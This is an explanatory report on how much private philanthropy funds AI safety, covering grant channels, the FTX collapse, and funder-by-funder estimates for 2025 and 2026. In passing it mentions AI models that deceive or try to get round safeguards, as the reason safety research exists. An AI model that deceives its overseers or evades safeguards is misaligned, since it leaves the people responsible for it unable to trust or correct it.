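# Philanthropic funding for AI safety and existential risk: how much there is, whether it is growing, and what that does to the value of a grant

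## What counts as philanthropic money for AI safety, and how does it reach a project?

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is money that private donors give to research, policy, security and training meant to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. It pays for most of the nonprofit work in the field. In 2025 it totaled hundreds of millions of dollars, going by Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of the field's funders. The largest share came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of its money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Far larger sums may follow, because owners and staff of AI companies have promised to give away part of their wealth, and one of those companies, Anthropic, listed its shares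 on 19 November 2026. People in the field disagree about how much money there is and how an increase affects the value of a single grant, in large part because they count different things.

AI safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make them do what their designers intend, and build safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get round them. Policy groups draft rules, security specialists try to keep models from being stolen, and training programmes bring in new people. Funders often group all this work under a broader heading, such as existential risk or global catastrophic risk. An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future. Global catastrophic risk (GCR) also covers disasters short of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic, so a GCR total normally includes biosecurity money that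 an AI safety total leaves out.

### Why donors pay for it

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) classes safety research as a public good, meaning that nobody can keep people who did not pay for it from benefiting. If one company pays for a better way to detect deception in AI models and publishes it, every rival can use it, so the company recovers only part of what the work is worth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the resulting free-rider problem, in which each developer gains from safety spending but would prefer that others pay for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms also have less reason to invest in prevention when damage is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and much of it falls on third parties.

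Markets do supply some safety, though. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushed the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider was likely to spend too little, because it did not collect the full benefit of its spending. The result is theoretical and concerns ordinary risks such as toxicity and misuse. It does not directly cover extinction, but the provider is also the party closest to the dangers that worry AI safety donors.

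The usual remedy for an undersupplied public good is government money, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for public grants to exploratory safety research on these grounds. Governments do fund some of this research, but their attention is less steady than the problem requires. A 2023 United States order that made developers share safety details with the government was revoked after the next change of administration. Donors fund work that governments do not. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on the progress of AI, is a typical grantee, since officials and journalists use its figures and few companies could make money by giving them away. The argument shows that there will be too little of such work without donors, but not how much would be enough.

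### Where the boundary runs

From here on, AI safety funding means private giving for technical research, policy, security and training aimed at reducing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It excludes government programmes, AI companies' spending on their own safety staff, venture investment and political donations. This definition fits the decision a donor faces, which is where to give when other donors are deciding the same thing. But the excluded money can still change what a grant achieves, because a safety team inside an AI company may do the same research the grant would have funded.

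Some funding is hard to classify. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a research fund of more than £27 million called the Alignment Project, whose backers include philanthropies as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Manifund found no published figure for what each backer contributed, so outsiders can't separate the charitable part. Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI companies to advance AI safety, and by default donates the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, so any profit buys malaria nets. The totals here exclude these investments. Grants to think tanks that study AI regulation count as philanthropic money, but donations to political candidates don't. US law bars foundations from funding election campaigns, so donors who want to do that use their own money.

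What counts as AI safety philanthropy depends as much on what the money funds as on who pays. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff separate the people and organisations working on extreme risk from AI ethics, which concentrates on bias, transparency, surveillance and inequality, and from "AI for good", in which charities use AI for tasks such as tracking wildlife or reading medical scans. They admit that the division is rough, since both AI safety and AI ethics groups worry about manipulation, privacy and lost jobs.

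The definition used can greatly change a funding total, even for a single funder. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, announced grants of $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) lists job training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy among the purposes. A count of "AI philanthropy" would include the whole sum, while Manifund's table puts the foundation's AI safety giving for 2025 at zero. Both figures are correct because the second covers only AI safety.

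### From a donor's shares to a salary

Suppose an engineer at a tech company owns shares worth $1 million and wants to use them to fund AI safety research. She could set up a private foundation, a legal entity that holds assets and makes grants. An ordinary grantmaking foundation must distribute roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, and has until the end of the following tax year to do so, according to *SOI Tax Stats*, the US Internal Revenue Service's glossary for its foundation statistics.

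More simply, she could open a donor-advised fund (DAF), an account at an existing charity. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *What are donor-advised funds?* compares it to a personal checking and savings account for giving. She transfers the shares, cannot take them back, and claims the tax deduction immediately. According to the IRS, the charity then has legal control of the money, while she may advise on where it goes. For tax purposes the gift is now complete, although no money has reached a researcher yet.

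Someone then has to find a project. Few donors have the time, so many rely on a grantmaker, a professional who looks for promising people, questions them and recommends a sum. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* is a fair guide to how a large grantmaking organization works. An investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short case for colleagues. If they are interested, an investigation follows, typically lasting one to three months and taking about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Senior staff then give conditional approval. Coefficient can move much faster. In 2026 it approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians twelve days after the first conversation.

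Coefficient generally sends its grant recommendation to a body that holds the money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and that body does the legal checks and pays the grant. The same grant can therefore appear under the donors, Coefficient or the paying institution, depending on the records. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad.

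The recipient finally spends the money on salaries, rent and computing. Some of it also goes to overheads, which Coefficient Giving caps at 10% of direct costs for universities and typically at 15% for others, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. If money is left at the end of a grant for a specific project, the recipient must ask for an extension or return it.

Other routes differ mainly in who owns the money and who picks the recipient. A foundation spends its own endowment or its founder's gifts, and its staff or board choose the grants. A donor adviser studies the options and makes recommendations, but the client owns the money and decides. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes Coefficient as "outsourced foundation staff" for Good Ventures, and Longview Philanthropy, an adviser founded in London, does similar work for other wealthy donors. Donors to a pooled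 fund let the fund choose the recipients. The Astralis Foundation, for example, combines money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, and its team selects the grants.

In a regranting programme, several individuals choose the grants. On Manifund's platform, a donor can give a budget to a regrantor, who then makes grants on their own judgement, sometimes within days. In a round with several evaluators, a panel judges a batch of applications and advises the funders, who decide how much to pay out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn finances, used twelve part-time recommenders for its main round in 2026. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform of the same type, had confirmed fifteen recommenders by November 2026 and adds a 5% fee to the grants.

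Organisations often mix these roles, and money can pass through several organisations. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has since begun making grants to individuals. Adding Coefficient's grants to BlueDot's would count some dollars twice. Manifund warns that its table counts some money twice in this way, though it thinks this does not change the overall picture much.

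### Wealth, pledges, commitments and payments

The OpenAI Foundation also shows how far apart headline numbers can be. Its wealth was about $130 billion in late 2025, but much of that was the paper value of a 26% stake in the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits under new foundation* reports that the foundation has "committed" $25 billion to health research and to reducing AI's risks, but the foundation hasn't said how quickly it will grant the money. Its $40.5 million round is about 0.03% of its wealth.

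That $25 billion is a pledge, which here means a stated intention to give, with no named recipient. A commitment is a grant that a funder has approved for a particular recipient, and a payment is money that the recipient has received. By late September 2026, according to a press report that Manifund cites, the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, across all its programmes. A writer could therefore describe the same foundation as having $130 billion, $25 billion, $750 million or $200 million for good causes.

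Even a careful funder's commitments and payments can differ, because grants often run for years. For example, a hypothetical foundation approves $12 million in November 2025 to support a new research institute for three years. It transfers half in January 2026 and half in January 2027. The institute needs time to hire, so its spending starts low and rises.

| What is counted ($ million) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total |
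|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Payments | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Spending by the institute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

The institute's funding for 2026 is zero if measured by commitments, $6 million by payments and $2 million by spending. The trend also depends on the measure. Between 2026 and 2027, commitments stay at zero, payments are flat and spending doubles. If the original donor had put her shares into a donor-advised fund in 2024, a statistic of gifts to charity would count the money in that year.

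Published totals depend on when each grant is counted. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives yearly figures as commitments, and the grants behind them include $68 million to Epoch AI over three years. That grant adds $68 million to one year's total if it is counted when approved, or about $23 million to each of three years if it is spread evenly. The IRS publishes some tables of foundation grants on a cash basis only, and others in which foundations may use accrual accounting, which can record a grant before the money is paid. Public grant lists can also lag. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that a page may be delayed by a backlog or held until the grantee makes its own announcement. As of November 2026, Coefficient's database still lacked a $160 million grant announced in July.

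### What one more grant does

A donor cannot tell from a total what her own gift will achieve. The field discusses this using a few terms from economics and charity evaluation. Marginal value is the good that the next dollar does, rather than the average good done by each dollar so far. The invented institute might spend its first $2 million on its founder's best idea and its last $2 million on a project she had put off because she doubted it. The average good per dollar could then be high even if another dollar would do little. Coefficient tries to learn about marginal value by asking applicants how they would use grants of different sizes.

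The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar that a funder will accept, so a good proposal can still be rejected for falling below it. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving told outside donors that it could typically find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. "Marginal" refers to the least cost-effective work Good Ventures would still fund, so the claim is more modest than saying these grants are two to five times better than Good Ventures' funding as a whole.

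An organisation has room for more funding if it could spend extra money on work that meets a funder's standard. For example, a group might have three good projects but only enough money for two. An organisation with plenty of money and nobody left to hire has little room for more funding, however good its past work.

Displacement happens when one donor's gift leads another to give less to the same recipient. If our engineer gives the institute $1 million and its main foundation cuts its own grant by $1 million, the institute has no more money than before. Her gift has in effect funded whatever the foundation does with the money it saved. A gift can also lead another donor to give more. Some policy groups want less than half of their budget to come from any one source, and Coefficient reports that for these groups, a dollar from a new donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more.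 A donor has to find out which effect her gift would have.

A field's absorptive capacity is the speed at which its people, managers and projects can turn new money into useful work. An institute whose budget doubles, for example, still has to find researchers to hire. Good grants also require applicants and people to assess them. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving's staff attribute large gaps in the field mainly to a lack of promising applications. In September 2026, Coefficient named its own staff time as the main limit on its growth.

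## How large was the pool before 2025, and what happened the last time it was expected to grow?

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, did almost all the explicit work on AI safety in 2014. Together they spent $1.75 million that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post that first ran on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog. Many of the field's early donors belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

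The post put spending at $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. (Some later summaries give about $9 million for 2017 instead.) These figures add up the budgets of projects that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and are meant to count money in the year the work happened. They include safety researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at a guessed $300,000 each, so they measure the size of the field rather than philanthropy. The total can also rise without any increase in work, because a researcher who left a thinly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much afterwards. Several researchers moved from nonprofits and universities to the companies around that time.

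The usual figure for 2019 is $40 million, from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. The estimate covers only donors who gave as part of the effective altruism movement, and AI received about a tenth of the $416 million they gave to all causes. 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, because many of them ran for several years, then added AI's share of a guessed $30 million a year from other donors. The author called the results extremely rough and had not checked them with the funders.

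AI Impacts counted what the field spent, while 80,000 Hours counted what one group of donors granted, so their figures don't show that funding quadrupled between 2017 and 2019. For example, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. That is almost three times AI Impacts' forecast for the whole field that year, which included only the time OpenAI's staff spent on safety. If 80,000 Hours included the grant in its average, the grant accounted for $10 million of the $40 million.

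The main funders' grant databases allow a more direct count for 2023. Open Philanthropy's lists about $46 million for AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn's main channel for giving, granted about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which specialises in small grants, granted about $4.3 million. The total is roughly $80 million, minus a small overlap because Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million to the LTFF.

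Coefficient Giving has since stated that in 2024, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. This is 3.7 times the 2023 figure from its database, but one year's growth probably doesn't explain the whole difference. "Fieldbuilding" means recruiting and training people, and such grants may appear in the database under a different heading from AI safety research. Multi-year commitments and delays in the database also distort the comparison. Some of the rise is presumably real, but Coefficient doesn't reconcile its total with the database, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributes. The $168 million may be too low for AI as a whole, since its description doesn't mention policy grants.

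| Year | $ million | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | Spending by the field | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | 6.6 | Spending by the field, including companies | AI Impacts |
| 2017 | 10.5 | The same, as a forecast | AI Impacts |
| 2019 | 40 | Yearly grants by effective altruist donors, partly averaged over 2017–2019 | 80,000 Hours |
| 2023 | 46 | AI safety grants by Open Philanthropy alone | Its public database |
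| 2023 | about 80 | AI safety grants by the three main funders | Public grant records |
| 2024 | 168 | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding by one funder | Coefficient Giving |

The upward trend is still clear enough, with yearly funding rising from under $2 million to well over $100 million in a decade, but a growth rate calculated from this table would mean very little.

### Who the early donors were

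In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that passed money on to researchers, according to *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches*. That was more than Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety by September 2016, which was about $7.5 million according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Moskovitz and Tuna soon became the main funders. Through Open Philanthropy they funded new academic centres, including Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley ($5.5 million), and later independent nonprofits. In 2023 they gave $6.9 million to Epoch AI and $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

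Tallinn, who made his money as a co-founder of Skype, began funding grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in 2017 and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019. People who had grown rich on cryptocurrency gave to MIRI in 2017 and again in 2021, when one anonymous donor sent it $15.6 million. The largest gift went to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, in cryptocurrency worth $665 million. A table that counted this gift in 2021 would show a large spike followed by an apparent crash.

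Small donors mostly gave through the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which opened in 2017. Its typical AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, and often paid for one person to retrain or do independent research for a few months. The fund also depended on Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40% of its income in 2022, while about half came from individuals giving directly.

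So the field relied heavily on one couple, whose wealth came largely from Facebook shares. If they lost interest, or if the shares fell far enough, the field could lose most of its funding. In 2021 a second fortune seemed to remove that danger.

### The boom of 2021 and 2022

The new fortune belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had planned since he was twenty to make as much money as possible and give it away. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), its co-founder Benjamin Todd estimated that $46 billion was committed to effective altruist causes. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion of this and the FTX team for $16.5 billion. For the largest donors, Todd took published estimates of their net worth and judged how much they meant to give. Donors were giving only about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the total.

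Todd warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion. The FTX entry was especially fragile because it depended on the company's valuation. In April 2021 Forbes had put Bankman-Fried's wealth at about $9 billion. In July private investors bought into FTX at a valuation of $18 billion. Forbes estimated that this one deal raised his wealth by $7.9 billion, to $16.2 billion, though it gave charities no additional money to spend.

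Todd argued from these figures that there was a "funding overhang", meaning more committed money than people able to use it. He illustrated this with admittedly half-invented numbers. In his example, there was $10 billion in 2015 and 2,500 people, 30% of whom would work for the donors' grantees at $100,000 a year each. Employing them would cost $75 million a year. If donors could spend 2% of the money every year forever, they would have $200 million a year to spend, leaving $125 million unused. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, salaries would cost $225 million a year and donors would have $1 billion to spend, leaving $775 million unused.

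Todd thought the overhang made "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate, less valuable. He typically valued one more well-suited grantmaker, research leader or founder as much as a new donor giving more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million.

The philosopher William MacAskill, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, went further the following spring, when Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth had reached $24 billion. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) reasoned that a second giant donor made it less likely that Moskovitz and Tuna had been a fluke, so he expected the money to keep growing. Donors who gave away only a 5% annual return on their assets would already have to find good uses for about $2 billion a year. He guessed that FTX's charitable fund might grant $300 million in 2022, still $1.2 billion less than the yearly return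 on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang.

MacAskill therefore advised charities to create projects that could absorb large sums, even at some cost in efficiency, and to worry less about frugality. He also argued from option value that organisations should build the capacity to spend money well, because they could leave it unused if it wasn't needed but couldn't build it overnight if it was. MacAskill was himself involved, since he sat on the team that gave away FTX's money. He and Todd both warned of the right risk. MacAskill wrote that funding could fall by a lot, "especially if FTX crashes", and Todd that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value. But the advice mostly assumed that this would not happen.

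### From $24 billion to $32 million

FTX's charitable arm opened its main fund for work on humanity's long-term future in February 2022. At launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle distribute up to $1 billion. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money, and three of his colleagues also contributed.

The fund tried several ways of spending quickly. It gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, usually reviewing and approving their choices within 72 hours. It invited applications from anyone, received more than 1,700 and funded 4% of them. Its own staff made the larger grants. In a June progress report, the FTX Future Fund (2022) counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

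Only $20 million of this went to artificial intelligence, compared with $30 million for biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes and $34 million for the effective altruism movement. Of the 76 AI grants, 60 came through regrantors, and many were small sums for people at the start of their careers. One person received $42,600 for salary and computing. The fund's staff liked regranting best because it turned up projects they would not have found, although more than half the regrantors had not yet made a grant. They were disappointed by the open call, which they had hoped would attract founders from outside effective altruism, because few applied.

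By 1 September the fund had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) gave a higher total because it added $50 million promised by regrantors to the $160 million from staff. The fund's public grant list for February to August suggests that about $32 million was for AI safety. The fund, backed by a fortune of $24 billion, had aimed to give up to $1 billion. It committed about $200 million to all causes, and the $32 million for AI safety was about one dollar in every 750 of the fortune.

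But $32 million was a lot for AI safety at the time. It equals about 70% of what Open Philanthropy's database lists for all of 2023, and the Future Fund had approved it in about six months.

The boom drew criticism, but the money disappeared soon after the debate began. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a retrospective on an effective altruist forum, collects posts from March to May 2022 with titles about bad optics, grift and drifting values. One post described newcomers swapping tips on how to feign interest in a cause to get a grant.

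In November 2022 FTX could not repay its customers. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In an open letter quoted in Fortune (2022), the staff wrote that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor." Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud.

An approved grant could now be worth nothing. The investigative newsroom ProPublica, for example, had a multi-year grant from Building a Stronger Future, another Bankman-Fried charity. The charity put on hold the instalments ProPublica expected in April 2023 and April 2024. ProPublica doesn't work on AI safety, but any grantee with a multi-year award from an FTX charity faced the same problem.

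Grantees could also lose money they had already received, because bankruptcy law can allow a failed company's estate to recover payments made shortly before the filing. FTX money that arrived after 11 August was at particular risk. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* recalls that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative returned some money voluntarily and that Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, repaid some in a settlement. It is unclear how much the fund's grantees returned in total, so the $32 million is an upper estimate of what AI safety groups received and kept from these grants.

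### The shortage that followed

Open Philanthropy, the obvious place to turn, temporarily paused most of its longtermist funding, a category that included AI safety and other work on the distant future. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it promised to honour its existing commitments, prevent damaging disruption at its core grantees and keep looking at urgent requests. It would consider FTX grantees who had lost their funding if they worked in its focus areas, but alongside all other applicants.

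This was probably hardest on individuals. Two-thirds of the grants that FTX's regrantors had made by June were for less than $50,000, an awkward size for a funder whose typical AI safety grant was five times as large. The LTFF was the natural replacement, but its AI safety grants for all of 2023 came to about $4.3 million, while FTX's regrantors had approved $11 million for AI in roughly four months. The LTFF could not have filled the gap even if it had funded only people who would otherwise have gone to a regrantor.

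Total giving did not collapse, however. Tallinn's fund granted $30 million to AI safety in 2023, more than half of the roughly $53 million it had given to the field since 2019. The three main funders together gave about twice the 2019 estimate, though the two figures may not be fully comparable. Money was short relative to plans, both for people whose grants had vanished and for projects that had grown expecting more funding, but the field was still larger than it had been a few years earlier.

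Todd's example helps explain how an overhang could give way to a shortage so fast. Without the FTX team's $16.5 billion, the $50 billion he assumed for 2021 falls to $33.5 billion. At 2%, this would still yield $670 million a year, $445 million more than the payroll. But the model measures what donors could afford to give, while researchers depend on what donors decide to give. Open Philanthropy, for example, had already held its total giving roughly level for several years after 2017, while it evaluated its work and built up its staff, even as the fortune behind it grew.

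MacAskill's point about option value looks weaker for the same reason. Spare capacity to spend money consists largely of salaried staff, some of whom have left other careers, and an organisation that expands for funding that never arrives has to let some of them go. The career advice was also hard to undo. 80,000 Hours revised it in May 2023, but a reader who had given up a lucrative job two years earlier could not necessarily get that job back. Expanding early might still have been right if large new funding was likely enough, but it needed a plan in case FTX failed, and a grantee with two more years of FTX instalments in its budget didn't have one.

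Another commenter on the same forum post thinks it would have helped to save more of the money, and credits the economist Philip Trammell, who had argued that donors should invest and wait. The reply is that FTX had awarded fairly little, and that unspent grants were what the bankruptcy estate could most easily reclaim. Savings held in FTX shares would have disappeared too. Saving would have protected the field only if Bankman-Fried had sold part of his stake early and given the proceeds away well before the bankruptcy. Todd had pointed out in 2021 that the founders could not sell much without crashing the price.

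Todd had also recommended diversification, which was the more useful precaution. He calculated that FTX shares and the cryptocurrency Ethereum were about five times as risky as Facebook stock, so they accounted for most of the risk in the movement's combined wealth even though they were less than half of its value. He advised smaller donors to hold other assets. But small donors could not have offset a loss on this scale, however careful they were. Sempere (2022), a forecaster who tracked the movement's finances, estimated that its wealth peaked at close to $50 billion, about half of which was Bankman-Fried's $24 billion. In 2023 Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of the AI safety money from the three main funders, and the field was once again relying on Moskovitz and Tuna.

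## How much is being given now?

Private donors committed roughly $500 million to $600 million to AI safety in 2025, and will probably commit between $1.4 billion and $1.85 billion in 2026. More than half of this comes from Coefficient Giving. By its own figures, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

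| Coefficient Giving's grants ($ million) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
| Technical AI safety alone | 46 | 157 | – |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 by September |

The figures for technical AI safety alone come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Funding for this work more than tripled from 2024 to 2025. If the technical grants are part of the larger total, funding for security and fieldbuilding grew by about 60%, from $122 million to $194 million.

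The split also helps explain the apparent jump from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024. Technical grants alone came to $46 million in 2024, so much of the jump probably comes from security and fieldbuilding grants that the 2023 figure left out.

The letter, dated March 2026, warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because staff might spend their time helping to start new organisations, which at first takes far more work per dollar than enlarging existing grants. Six months later, Coefficient expected its AI commitments to nearly triple. The March forecast was too cautious, so a funder can badly misjudge its own giving only a few months ahead. Most published figures for 2026 are also forecasts.

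The $1 billion also won't all reach grantees in 2026. For example, Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, to cover two years.

Suppose Coefficient paid half of every grant in the year of approval and half in the next. Grantees would then have received about $260 million in 2025 and would receive about $675 million in 2026. In 2027 they would receive $1 billion even if new commitments stopped growing. The real payment schedule is surely messier, but organisations will probably have more to spend in 2027 whatever donors decide next.

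### The main funders together

Manifund's Bulletin has the most useful list of yearly figures for the field. The list covers thirteen funders, and Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses from public information. The last column below gives the basis for each 2026 figure.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The funder's own statement |
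| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | Target for the end of the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | Private communications |
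| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, projected to December |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | about 10 | One year's share of a longer pledge |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants so far, projected to December |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left in the fund it replaced |
| Sum | about 566 | about 1,852 | Addition |

The totals simply add up the rows, which makes the table look more exact than it is. Only about $83 million of the 2026 total comes from tallies of actual grants or recommendations, in the rows for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, BlueDot and Manifund. Another $1 billion comes from Coefficient's statement, and $445 million comes from targets, upper limits and forecasts from Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and Lightcone Commons. The remaining $324 million is largely Manifund's estimates and private information.

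The figure in Coefficient's row for 2025 depends on the counting method, even though the money has already been committed. Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund listed 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the GCR Opportunities Fund listed 43 worth $85.0 million. The total of $409.3 million is $58 million higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million.

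Neither figure is clearly wrong. The GCR Opportunities Fund may include grants unrelated to AI, since its name covers all global catastrophic risks. Coefficient's $351 million may leave out policy grants, as its 2024 figure does. Manifund takes the public list to be incomplete because the $351 million is more than the AI fund's total. That follows only if none of the fieldbuilding money is in the GCR Opportunities Fund.

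The figures for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, have a similar problem of scope. The EA Forum entry *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its grants at around $30 million in 2025, and Manifund uses this figure for AI safety. But Macroscopic also funds animal welfare and work on reason and democracy. Its figure for 2026 is the most it plans to give across all these areas.

### Targets and estimates for 2026

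The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least reliable of the large entries. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", and Manifund raised that figure to $250 million to cover the full year. By 1 November the foundation hadn't published a list of the grants. The programme also covers AI's effects on young people and defences against biological threats, so some of the money would fall outside AI safety even if the foundation gave the full amount.

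Longview's $200 million target for 2026 comes from a hiring page that is no longer online, and no live page on its site gives a target for that year. However, the figure seems to be supported by the site's running total of AI grants, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. If the increase consists of new grants, Longview directed $177 million in half a year.

Astralis reported in August that it had "mobilized" more than $60 million in 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million by December. It separately set a goal of granting $100 million in 2027, so the 2026 target probably includes money that Astralis raises but may not grant until later.

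Manifund has published two estimates of how much the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which specialises in urgent grants, will give in 2026. The estimate is $40 million in the Bulletin and $25 million in Manifund's grant database. The fund reports having raised more than $30 million since it began in 2023. To give $40 million in 2026, it would need a good deal of new money, unless it has already raised far more than $30 million.

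The GTR AI Safety Fund's $10 million is a yearly rate. In September 2026 its founder, the German investor Jan Beckers, committed to giving €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. But the fund had only three and a half months left in 2026 to find projects.

Published totals can change. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its recommendations on 30 September and lowered the expected payout by $1.4 million, to $63.6 million, within about two weeks. Most of this money goes to AI, though the fund has a wider purpose.

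### Where the same dollar appears twice

The clearest case of double counting in the Bulletin's table involves the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. It is sending around $2 million to Lightcone Commons' first round and used about $900,000 to start its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The Transformative AI Fund's row includes money from the old fund that is also counted in Lightcone's $45 million.

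The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund's website. These grants came to $2.77 million in 2026 up to 1 November, and the table counts them under both names. BlueDot's $11 million may also include money from Coefficient, but BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, so outsiders can't tell which donor's money it is passing on.

These overlaps total less than $16 million, or under 1% of the 2026 sum. The overlap could be larger because Moskovitz is personally funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and was expected to put about $5 million into Lightcone's. Coefficient doesn't make clear whether its $1 billion includes this money. If it does, the total overlap rises to about $50 million, still less than 3% of the sum. Manifund is right that double counting doesn't change the overall picture, and the targets matter far more.

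The table also overstates how fast some of the money is growing. Its total rises 3.3-fold between 2025 and 2026, but it has no 2025 entry for Astralis, which raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months and probably granted some of that in 2025. Giving by the funders with tallies for both years grew more slowly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving rises by about 80%, with much of the increase due to Moskovitz, and Manifund's rises by about a third. Coefficient's own series, which covers the same kinds of grants throughout, nearly triples.

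### A cautious range

A low estimate can replace each target with the smallest figure that has reasonable support, and remove the known overlaps.

| Funder | 2025, low ($ million) | 2026, low ($ million) | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 850 | Own figure for 2025; possible biosecurity money removed for 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 130 | Only the grants it described in June |
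| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 177 | Only the increase reported by June |
| Macroscopic | 15 | 50 | Half of each total, as a guess at AI's share |
| Astralis Foundation | 0 | 60 | Only what it had raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 34 | 63 | Recommended grants only |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 43 | LTFF money removed |
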